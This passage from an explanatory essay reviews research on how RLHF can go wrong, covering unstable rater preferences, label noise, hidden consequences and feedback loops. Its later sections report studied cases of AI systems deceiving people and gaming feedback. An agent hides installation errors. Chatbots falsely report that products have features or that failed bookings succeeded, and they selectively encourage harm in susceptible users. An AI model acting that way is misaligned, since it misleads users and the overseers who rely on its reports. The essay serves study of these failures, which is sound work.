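The written explanations support this reading. Language models sorted them by which answer they described, and Wu checked the results:

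| What the explanation described | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The answer the participant had originally chosen | 69 |
| The swapped answer on the screen | 42 |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 |
| The swap itself | 18 |

When participants missed a swap and based their explanation on one of the two answers, 62% of the explanations fit their original choice, even though the other answer was on the screen. These participants apparently remembered something about the answer they had preferred. In the other 42 explanations, participants justified the answer they had rejected. One participant chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet. A developer therefore can't rely on written reasons to check that a choice was well founded.

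A better test of whether choices are arbitrary would show people the same pairs again later, which Wu lists as future work. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. This is more direct evidence of unreliable choices, though some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in taste.

Replacing human raters with language models doesn't necessarily help. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, but some relied on the reasons they had written earlier in the conversation. When Wu had DeepSeek-R1 give its first choice without reasons, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. In a separate test, Wu described the choice correctly but urged the models to reconsider, and the median model gave in 91% of the time.

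### How many wrong labels does it take?

To test how unreliable labels affect a reward model, Wu flipped a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two small reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Flipping 16% of labels halved the smaller model's average margin (the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's), and flipping 33% halved the larger model's. Accuracy on unaltered test data changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

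Most of this follows from arithmetic. If raters prefer an answer with probability $p$ and a fraction $s$ of labels are flipped at random, the new probability is

$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2s)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Like random changes in a rater's state, random flips shrink the gap between two scores without reversing it, as long as they affect fewer than half the labels. With 16% of labels flipped, a 75% preference becomes 67%, and the gap falls from 1.10 to 0.71. (By this formula, flipping 25% should at least halve every gap, so the larger model held up better than an exact fit would.)

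A smaller margin matters less if the penalty constant β can be lowered to compensate. If all gaps shrink by half, halving β cancels the effect. But random flips shrink strong preferences more than weak ones, so the correction isn't exact.

Errors concentrated in particular pairs are worse than errors spread at random. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller reward model disagreed with the original about which answer was better in 40% of test pairs. Disagreement was 23% after flipping the 30% with the largest margins, and 44% after flipping half of all labels at random.

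We'd expect raters to have the weakest preferences on close pairs, but random choices there would do less damage than Wu's experiment did. Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, while a rater who has no preference and tosses a coin would reverse only about half of them. To do as much damage, raters would have to be wrong about close pairs systematically, for example by always falling for the same misleading cue.

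Accuracy alone may not reveal the damage from flipped labels. Wu also used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half the labels were flipped, the reward model trained on the original labels scored the corrupted model's picks no higher than random ones, but the corrupted model's scores for its picks kept rising as it chose from more answers.

### The screen and the question

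Developers decide what raters see and are asked, and both can affect the labels. Lambert and colleagues cite a 2011 work by Salha to support their point about the layout of the options. They conclude that a numerical model of preferences may matter less than how it is built into a tool that people use.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, isolated the effect of the question's wording. Participants learned a simple driving game in which they lost a point for each move, gained one for a coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. They then compared pairs of short routes. One group saw the question "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

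All three groups had learned the same rewards, so any difference between them must come from how people turned those rewards into choices. A route that collects coins but leads away from the goal has a better immediate outcome than a direct route to the goal, but it reflects worse decisions. The question about immediate outcomes shifted choices slightly in the expected direction. The question about decision-making shifted them less, and that effect was not statistically significant. Each group had only nine people.

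In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to make people consider where each route would leave them instead led them to base their choices significantly more on the quality of the decisions. It had no significant effect in the intended direction. Designers evidently can't assume that people will understand a question as intended.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think developers can use this influence. When they taught participants a rule for comparing routes, the participants' choices followed it much more closely, and in some cases the researchers could learn a better reward function from those choices. If people have to construct their preferences anyway, it may be reasonable to help them do so in a way the algorithm can learn from.

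*Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) describes RLHF as a mixture of survey research and content moderation. In commercial labelling, developers often tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter or combine the judgements that disagree. A label may therefore be meant to record the developer's standard, in which case the rater's own taste is a source of error. Lambert and colleagues ask whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

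Raters may also interpret the same instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating questions can't detect this, because each rater may apply their own interpretation consistently. Outsiders have little chance of checking how raters interpreted the instructions. Lambert reports that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

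### Do people choose differently when they are training an AI?

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would teach an AI to play the game.

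Those participants held out for fair splits more often, even when this cost them money. WashU reports that the pattern appeared in five experiments of about 200 to 300 people each. It persisted after the researchers told participants that their decisions no longer trained an AI.

It isn't clear why people changed their behavior when training the AI. The researchers didn't ask about motives. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports that one of them, Wouter Kool, suggested the situation may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The game is also very different from comparing two pieces of text.

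If the effect carries over to RLHF, it doesn't necessarily make the labels worse. Raters who enjoy flattery might still mark it down because they don't want chatbots to flatter everyone. Their labels would then arguably be a better guide to how a chatbot should behave, though a poor guide to what they would enjoy as users. Paid raters generally know they are training an AI, so their labels alone can't show what they would have chosen if they hadn't known.

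### When is a 75% preference good enough?

A defender of reward models can accept that people construct their preferences and still use the labels. If someone picks B over A in 75% of contexts, they have a measurable but fairly weak preference for B. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference can be defensible when someone's choices vary because they weigh legitimate considerations differently on different occasions. For example, a rater can reasonably find the reply about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive the next.

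They don't extend this to non-attitudes or to choices that depend on wording or layout. In those cases the percentage may be accurate, but part of it measures something the language model shouldn't learn.

The defence also requires the developer to have sampled the contexts. Suppose B wins 75% of the time when the question is "Which answer is more helpful?" but 45% when it is "Which answer would you rather receive?" If the developer asks both equally often, B wins 60% of the time overall, which gives a reward gap of 0.41. Asking only the first question gives a gap of 1.10. At β = 0.1, full optimisation would then multiply the odds of B by 59,049 instead of 58.

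A small experiment with randomly assigned wordings would reveal this difference, while collecting more labels with the same question would not. The experiment would also cost much less than relabelling the whole dataset. The developer would still have to decide which question better fits the chatbot's purpose, since an average over two wordings is only useful if both are reasonable ways to ask.

These problems matter much less for pairs with a large difference in quality. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences in many such cases. If almost everyone prefers a correct answer to gibberish under any reasonable wording, it matters little that they formed the preference only a moment earlier.

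## What if the quality of an answer depends on consequences the rater cannot see?

A rater can firmly prefer one answer and still be wrong about which is better. In the presentation example, whether the blunt or the sympathetic answer gives better advice depends partly on how the presentation goes, and the rater has to choose before it happens. Many judgements of text are also forecasts, about whether code will keep working, a plan will succeed, or shopping advice will lead the buyer to the right television.

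Unseen consequences don't by themselves rule out a score computed from text. If an answer to a given prompt leads to a good outcome 70% of the time, that rate is a fixed property of the prompt and answer, and a reward model could in principle learn it. But the reward model learns from raters' choices, so its scores depend on whether and how well raters anticipate consequences.

### What a rater might be comparing

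Researchers have mostly studied this with short clips of behaviour, because a clip usually stops before the task does. Write $s_t$ for the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action taken and $r_t$ for the reward. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest average total reward available from situation $s$ onwards, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the same total if the next action has to be $a$. Someone judging a clip of $n$ steps might then care about any of these:

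- Partial return, the reward collected during the clip: $\sum_t r_t$.
- Regret, the amount by which the decisions fell short of the best available ones: $\sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$.
- Change in expected return, the reward collected plus the change in prospects: $\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0)$.

Each of these can replace the score in the Bradley–Terry formula, though regret needs a minus sign because lower regret is better. Most RLHF research assumes partial return, the only one of the three that ignores everything after the clip.

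The measures can disagree in the driving game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used to test question wordings. Each move loses one point, a coin earns one and the goal earns 50. Suppose the van starts five moves from the goal, so the best available total is 50 − 5 = 45. One path goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin on the third, while the other goes three moves towards the goal.

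| Path | Partial return | Best total from where it ends | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the goal, with a coin | −2 | 42 | −5 | 5 |
| Towards the goal | −3 | 48 | 0 | 0 |

A rater who judges by partial return picks the path with the coin 73% of the time, while one who judges by either of the other measures picks the path towards the goal 99% of the time.

The change in expected return is always the negative of the regret when luck plays no part, but the two can differ when it does. Suppose someone buys a $2 lottery ticket that pays out $1 on average, and wins $100. The change in expected return is $98, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision, with a regret of $1.

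### People look past the end of the clip

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested whether regret or partial return better predicts human choices. They taught people the rewards in a version of the driving game, then asked them to compare pairs of short paths. The final dataset had 1,812 choices from 50 people. Regret predicted the choices with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Regret therefore typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, and partial return about 54%.

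That isn't a large difference, but there is more direct evidence that people were thinking ahead. Among pairs with the same difference in reward collected, people still tended to favour the path whose prospects had improved more. With large datasets, regret and partial return both led to near-optimal driving, but with small ones regret did so more often. The researchers also had to add pairs chosen to suit partial return. Without them, it produced worse driving than random moves.

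Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later tried to make people's choices fit a chosen measure, either partial return or regret. They showed some participants each path's value on that measure, trained others to work it out, and reworded the question for others. The table gives the share of choices that each measure predicted in the control group and in the group they tried to influence.

| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
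|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training people to use it | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |
| Training in one game, testing in another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |

In every control group, regret predicted more choices than partial return did, which supports the 2022 result. Showing people the quantities had a large effect, but it's impractical because a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward function.

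Training people is practical, but training in regret didn't carry over to a second game, which had a spaceship and different rewards. Participants who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to focus than those who had learned partial return, and they were less confident in their calculations, so the researchers suspect fatigue. There was also less room to improve, since the control group's choices already matched regret 73% of the time. Each group in this test had only ten people.

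Training in partial return, which ignores what happens next, did carry over, although people agreed with that rule less than with regret (4.8 against 6.6 on a seven-point scale). So far, partial return has been easier to teach than regret, which requires people to calculate what happens next.

### A score can already contain a forecast

These results suggest a different reading of an ordinary reward model. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, treat the conversation so far as the situation and the chatbot's answer as a single action. If raters judge answers by regret, the score estimates

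$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

which researchers call the optimal advantage. It is zero for the best possible answer and negative for any other.

Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of each answer separately, even though a conversation may have many turns. This would ignore the rest of the conversation if the score were the reward for one turn. But an advantage already takes later turns into account, so if the score is an advantage, picking the highest-scoring answer each time is correct.

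This is a good argument for the single score, because it means a function of the text can represent consequences that aren't in the text. But the argument requires raters to forecast those consequences correctly, and it assumes that whoever acts next will make the best possible decisions. A terse code fix may be the best answer for an expert who will test it, but a bad one for a beginner who will use it without testing. Unless the prompt shows which of them is asking, the score has to average over both.

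### When the rater sees only part of what happened

Raters may also not know what a system has already done. A chatbot may have read web pages or run commands in the background, and the rater sees only its final report. A rater with more time could find the hidden differences in Xing's model, but not these actions, because they aren't shown on the screen.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a rater who sees some observation $o$, forms a belief $B$ about what happened, and judges by the average return under that belief. If $G(s)$ is the true total reward of a sequence of events $s$, the rater's choices reflect

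$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s').$$

With enough comparisons, ordinary RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, and then trains the system to produce events that look good to the rater.

One of their examples is an agent that installs graphics software and can hide any error messages. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −8, because it is harder to fix. Skipping the installation is worth 0. If the log is empty, the agent may have skipped the installation or hidden a failure. If the rater thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, the empty log seems worth 0.25 × (−8) = −2.

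| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with errors visible | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 1 | 4 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −2 |

Training would therefore favour hiding the errors. With these numbers, that would change only if the rater thought an empty log meant a hidden failure more than 62.5% of the time. Lang and colleagues simulated a similar example and found that the trained agent changed its behaviour where their theory predicted.

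They also prove a general result. Let $J$ be a policy's true average return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average return in the rater's eyes. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates it, and $E^-$ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-.$$

Suppose no policy both looks best and is truly best. The best-looking policy then has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. It must therefore have a higher $E^+$, a lower $E^-$, or both.

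Lang and colleagues call a higher $E^+$ deceptive inflation, because the policy looks better partly by creating a false impression of success. They call a lower $E^-$ overjustification, because the policy gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends the weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. It doesn't require the system to intend to deceive anyone.

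*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) recounts an early example in which a human evaluator gave positive feedback to a simulated robot hand that was in front of a ball. The paper proposes treating feedback as a response to what the rater believes happened. If the rater thought the hand had grasped the ball, approval would count as evidence that people value grasping, and placing the hand in front of the ball would get no credit.

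Accounting for raters' beliefs requires knowing what those beliefs are. Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four toy cases with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of the cases, while the version that accounted for beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck.

Even knowing the rater's beliefs exactly isn't always enough to infer what the rater values. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had set errors to be hidden. If the rater considers the two cases equally likely, a value of 10 for each produces the same choices as 0 when errors were left visible and 20 when they were set to be hidden, because the rater's choices depend only on the average. These two sets of values can't be distinguished with any amount of data on those choices, and the agent might learn from the second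 that hiding errors is desirable.

The 2025 paper describes a rater's belief in terms of how strongly the behaviour seems to show certain features, such as the hand holding the ball. This is more realistic than assuming the rater has a belief about every detail of a computer's state, but the work is theoretical, and a developer would still have to find out what raters believe.

### Rating after the outcome

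Another approach is to delay the rating until the rater knows what happened. Waiting for real outcomes is slow and would expose people to the effects of bad advice, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the outcomes instead. A simulated user talks to a chatbot and makes a decision, a language model generates the consequences, and the rater then judges the conversation.

The main setting was an online shop where the chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. Buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement had a utility of −1, and buying nothing had a utility of 0. A suitable purchase had a utility of up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product.

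When the researchers trained a chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A chatbot trained on ratings given after the outcome correctly said that none of the options had 8K resolution.

The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people:

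| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots before they learned the outcome, so their immediate ratings couldn't distinguish the one that helped people from the one that left most of them regretting their decision.

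The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on how the chatbot describes the products. Exaggerating a television's features can raise the customer's hopes, but it doesn't change what the television can do. Liang and colleagues argue that this benefit remains even if the simulation is inaccurate, since the chatbot still has no incentive to distort the rater's forecast. They are right about that incentive, but an inaccurate simulation could still teach the chatbot to give bad advice for other reasons.

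The experiment also tested hindsight in a very easy case, since checking whether a television has 8K resolution takes a moment, while the effects of medical or career advice may take years to appear. A language model, not people, supplied the ratings used for training. In the human study, only buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, so someone the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase would have had no reason to lower their rating.

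### Is a score valid once the outcome is included?

In the shop, the requirement, the purchase and the prices determine the utility, so including the outcome gives a valid scalar function. Lang and colleagues cite a more general result. If a rater sees everything that happened and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with one fixed return function, the choice probabilities determine that function up to a constant.

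Knowing the outcome can give raters information that the text leaves out. It doesn't help if two buyers value the same slow, cheap laptop differently, or if one buyer changes their mind about it after a month. The developer also has to decide when to ask buyers for their ratings.

The Pell Grant problem also arises when the hidden context is luck, which can make the answer that is worse on average score higher. Suppose answer A recommends a repair that saves $10 in 80% of cases and costs $100 in the rest, while answer B recommends leaving the machine alone. Following A loses $12 on average. But if each rater sees one outcome and picks the answer that turned out better, A wins 80% of the comparisons and the reward model scores it 1.39 higher than B.

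Adding the outcome to the reward model's input doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In an example from Knox and colleagues' 2022 paper, a gamble has an even chance of winning or losing, and a loss is worth −10. The gamble is better than a safe option worth 0 if a win is worth 11, but worse if a win is worth 9. In both cases, raters who see the outcomes and choose without error prefer winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing, so their choices can't show whether to gamble.

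A developer could ask raters to grade outcomes on a common scale and average the grades. Raters could also judge the decision instead of the outcome, but then they would again have to predict its consequences.

### Long tasks

These problems are worse for agents that take hundreds of actions on one task. The rater can't see as much of the work, and the effect of an early action may not appear until the end.

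Scores for individual steps can't safely be added up if they were learned from comparisons. Suppose an agent loses one point for every step until it finishes, so the best policy is to finish quickly. If we add two points to every step, the agent gains one point per step instead, and the best policy is never to finish. Knox and colleagues point out that comparisons between clips of equal length come out the same in both cases, because the extra points cancel.

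Knox and colleagues (2023) reduce this problem by adding imaginary steps after the task ends and fixing the reward for those steps at zero. This gives the other scores a reference point, though it didn't completely remove the error in their tests.

Scoring only the finished task avoids adding up steps, but it leaves one number to guide hundreds of actions without showing which of them mattered. *RELACE* (2026) addresses this by reviewing each attempt once its outcome is known. It adds the final observation to the prompt and measures how this changes the score the model gives to each action it took. An action whose score rises sharply probably contributed to the outcome.

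The method can work without access to the full state of the agent's environment, which makes it practical for real software tasks. But without that access, it needs an informative final observation. If an agent hides an error and neither the final observation nor the reward reflects it, looking back from the outcome won't reveal which action caused the problem.

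## What if the trained system changes the people who judge it?

A chatbot can change the standards people judge it by. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on human feedback and millions of people use it. Some of them come to expect its style. When the developer collects new feedback from these users, the next reward model learns preferences that the last chatbot helped to form, and the cycle repeats. This shift depends on what the developer trained the chatbot to do, whereas a shift caused by the labelling task itself need not.

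As a made-up example, suppose 55% of users prefer an agreeable answer, A, to a blunt one, B, and each round of training starts from a model that is equally likely to give either. With the penalty constant β at 0.1, full optimisation makes the chatbot give A 88% of the time. Suppose also that after each round, the share of users who prefer A moves a tenth of the way towards the share of answers they see that are A. In the next round 58% prefer A, and after five rounds 72% do. If 45% had preferred A at the start, only 28% would prefer it after five rounds. Each reward model fits its own data perfectly, so a test of its accuracy wouldn't reveal that users' preferences had changed.

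Users could also tire of what they see. If their preference moves away from the share of A by 30% of the distance between them, then 55% becomes 45% after one round and 55% again after the next, and the chatbot keeps switching between the two answers. Lambert and colleagues mention a similar possibility, in which desired capabilities come and go as developers repeatedly tune popular models on users' experiences. Lambert writes in Interconnects that "the system is always behind" when modelling preferences, which describes the case where users tire. When users adapt instead, the new data increasingly match the chatbot's answers, which may be harder to notice.

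### Feedback outside the problem specification

For the claim that dynamics outside the problem specification influence people's decisions, the 2023 paper cites Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*. This is a policy white paper by the same three authors and Sarah Dean. It distinguishes three kinds of feedback:

- Control feedback: the system reacts to what it observes according to a fixed rule. A thermostat turns on the furnace when the room gets cold.
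- Behavioural feedback: the system changes its rule in response to rewards. A smart thermostat learns how quickly to turn on the furnace to keep the temperature steady.
- Exogenous feedback, or exo-feedback: the world around the system changes in response to it. Smart thermostats may change what people consider a comfortable home.

For a chatbot, control feedback is replying to the user's last message, behavioural feedback is training on the scores, and exo-feedback includes any change in what users want. The standard RLHF objective leaves out exo-feedback because it treats the reward model as fixed.

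The white paper discusses recommendation systems, self-driving cars and power grids, not people who label chatbot answers. It therefore supports the general point that a system can change its surroundings in ways its designer didn't account for, but it isn't evidence for Lambert and colleagues' example of preferences shifting over a long run of comparisons.

Gilbert and colleagues add that such loops aren't unique to reinforcement learning, because any model that developers retrain on fresh data can cause them. Switching from a reward model to DPO wouldn't remove the loop if the new comparisons still came from users of the previous version.

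### Which version of the person should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal model of the problem. They add a variable $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else in the person that affects how they evaluate what the system does. The system's action $a_t$ can change both the outside situation $s_t$ and the person:

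$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Each state $\theta$ of the person has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. This makes $\theta$ similar to the hidden context $z$ that Siththaranjan and colleagues studied, except that the system can influence $\theta$.

The same action can now have several different rewards, so the developer has to decide whose judgement to use. Three natural choices, over $H$ steps, are to maximise the expected value of:

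- $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, which judges every step by the person's initial preferences.
- $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, which judges each step by the preferences the person has at that step.
- $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, which judges every step by the preferences the person ends up with.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. His evaluations are:

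| Bob's state | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts three times:

| Preferences used | Total if the system always leaves him alone | Total if it always shows conspiracies | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leave him alone |
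| Current | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show conspiracies |
| Final | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Show conspiracies |

(Policies that mix the two actions do worse than the best policy in every row.)

With current preferences, Bob's first reaction counts against influencing him, but his later approval outweighs it. With only two steps, the system would leave him alone, because that totals 20 and showing conspiracies totals 0. Showing conspiracies becomes the best policy at three steps, and making Bob's first objection ten times stronger, at −1,000, only delays this to 13 steps. With final preferences, his objection never counts, and influencing him is best even if the system acts only once.

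Judging by Bob's initial preferences gives the answer most people would want here, but only because he started in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the totals are 300 for showing him conspiracies and −300 for leaving him alone. By that standard, the system should keep him a conspiracy theorist and bring him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

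Judging by initial preferences can also push people into a state they come to dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that follows his initial preferences gets him to become one. He then dislikes being a poet, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his initial self would have wanted it to.

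### Which choice do existing methods make?

Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already make this choice without noticing. Training a recommender to maximise clicks over a long period scores each step by users' current preferences, because users click on what they want at the time. Standard RLHF is closest to using final preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Learning a reward model once and then using it to train a chatbot for long conversations is closest to using initial preferences.

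These matches are loose, as the paper acknowledges. Ordinary RLHF also resembles a one-step objective, since it usually scores each answer separately. Changing a user's tastes over several months doesn't increase the reward for a chatbot trained this way against a fixed reward model. Users' tastes may still change as a side effect, and the next round of data will then include the change.

Keeping the system short-sighted can prevent influence that takes time to increase its reward, as in Bob's case with current preferences. But clickbait gets clicks immediately and disappoints people later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will choose it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. With a longer horizon, a system can account for delayed harm, but it can also gain from influencing people slowly.

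### Can a stricter rule separate good influence from bad?

The paper compares eight objectives. One scores the system by the preferences the person would have had without it. This allows for natural change, but it can still favour pushing the would-be poet into poetry, and it gives no credit for helping someone develop better preferences. Another maximises current satisfaction but forbids the system from changing how the person's preferences develop at all, which rules out even a good teacher's influence.

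Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that permits influence only if every version of the person that the system could bring about agrees to it. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ according to the person in state $\theta$. The policy has to satisfy

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the developer picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

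In Bob's case, only inaction passes the strict rule, since natural Bob objects to every conspiracy video. Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she rates nudges at 100 and wants them even for times when she'll be tired. The strict rule forbids these nudges too. If a developer thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the recommender should leave Bob alone, no rule that uses only these numbers can produce both results.

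One objection is that adding natural Bob's −100 to influenced Bob's 100 assumes that both versions of him use the same scale, and neither the utility theorem nor a set of comparisons provides one. Carroll and colleagues accept that this comparison is disputed. The problem is greatest for the objective based on current preferences, because that objective adds up the judgements of different versions of a person. Using only initial or only final preferences avoids the addition, but it ignores one version of the person.

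### Would it help to give the reward model the person's state?

If the missing context is $\theta$, a developer could in principle add it to the input. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen an objective, a single scalar reward function can represent it. In their proof, the reward function takes the whole history as input, including the person's states, and returns zero until the end, when it returns the total value of that history. The objective based on current preferences needs only the present situation and the person's present state as input.

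Changing preferences don't rule out a scalar function, but they do affect which inputs it needs. A function of the text may be enough if the developer judges every answer by one fixed state of one person. If the developer judges by current preferences, the function also needs the person's state, because the same answer should score 100 for Bob in one state and −100 in the other.

The theorem doesn't help anyone choose the objective. A developer could know exactly how Bob would evaluate every action in both states and still not know whether to show him conspiracies. In practice, the developer would also have to infer Bob's state and learn how it changes, but the paper assumes that both are known. It suggests learning them by pooling data from many people, assuming that people in the same state have the same reward function and change in the same way.

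### How much do recommenders change what people want?

Recommenders are the obvious place to look for this effect because they have learned from their users' behaviour for years. In a 2022 paper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three of the researchers behind the conspiracy example studied how recommenders shift users' preferences. They estimated these changing preferences from users' histories, but their experiments used simulated users. Simulation let them know each user's true preferences, which nobody can observe directly on a real platform. However, the size of the shift also depended on the psychology they built into the simulation.

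Evidence from real platforms is harder to interpret. In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues cite a *New York Times* investigation into how YouTube's recommendations affected daily life and politics in Brazil, and report that over 70% of views on the site came from recommended videos. That figure shows that recommendations reach widely, but not what the same viewers would have wanted without them. Gilbert and colleagues also ask whether the political harm from conspiracy videos comes from their mere presence on a platform or from what the company chose to optimise.

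People's behaviour can change without their preferences changing. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that commercial recommenders mostly infer preferences from what people do, because past behaviour predicts future behaviour better than ratings do. Someone who watches more angry videos after a month of recommendations may have come to like them, or may just find them hard to ignore and wish the site would stop showing them.

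### Chatbots that learn whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when developers train a chatbot directly on users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Another language model played all the users and decided whether they would give a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings using KTO, a method that works with ratings of single answers instead of comparisons, then collected ratings of the new version and repeated the process.

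Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted approval for it. It learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, since they couldn't see the error. On political questions, it learned to agree even with extreme views.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that these users would reward the chatbot for harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them while giving the rest appropriate advice. It could identify the susceptible users from background information in the prompt, such as a description of the user as gullible, but the result also held with other cues.

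A calculation shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose the 2% of users who are susceptible approve of encouragement 90% of the time and honest advice 30% of the time, while other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and honest advice 80% of the time. Giving everyone honest advice would get 79.0% approval, and giving everyone encouragement would get 11.6%. Giving encouragement only to the susceptible users and honest advice to the rest would get 80.2%. Targeting gets the most approval because it raises approval among susceptible users without lowering it among the others. The overall gain over honest advice for everyone is only 1.2 percentage points, so a developer who looks at average satisfaction could easily miss what caused it.

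Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change in the model trained with 2% susceptible users. Adding safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming success and learned to deceive users in another way, by talking them out of booking. For example, it raised doubts about the weather at their destination.

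The study is good evidence that training can find and exploit a weakness in feedback, even a rare one. It can't show how many real users have such weaknesses, because the researchers wrote them into the simulation. It is weaker evidence that training changes preferences than that it exploits existing ones, because most of the conversations ended after one or two exchanges and the therapy users already wanted encouragement. The simulated users who came closest to being changed were those who asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If the chatbot talked them into it, they had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, a setup Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was too unstable to make harmful behaviour significantly worse than the shorter training had.

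Paid raters offer some protection because a chatbot normally has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general but can't tailor them to one person. This protection is weaker when raters hold the conversation themselves, as they did for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, because their messages can reveal something about them.

### The GPT-4o update

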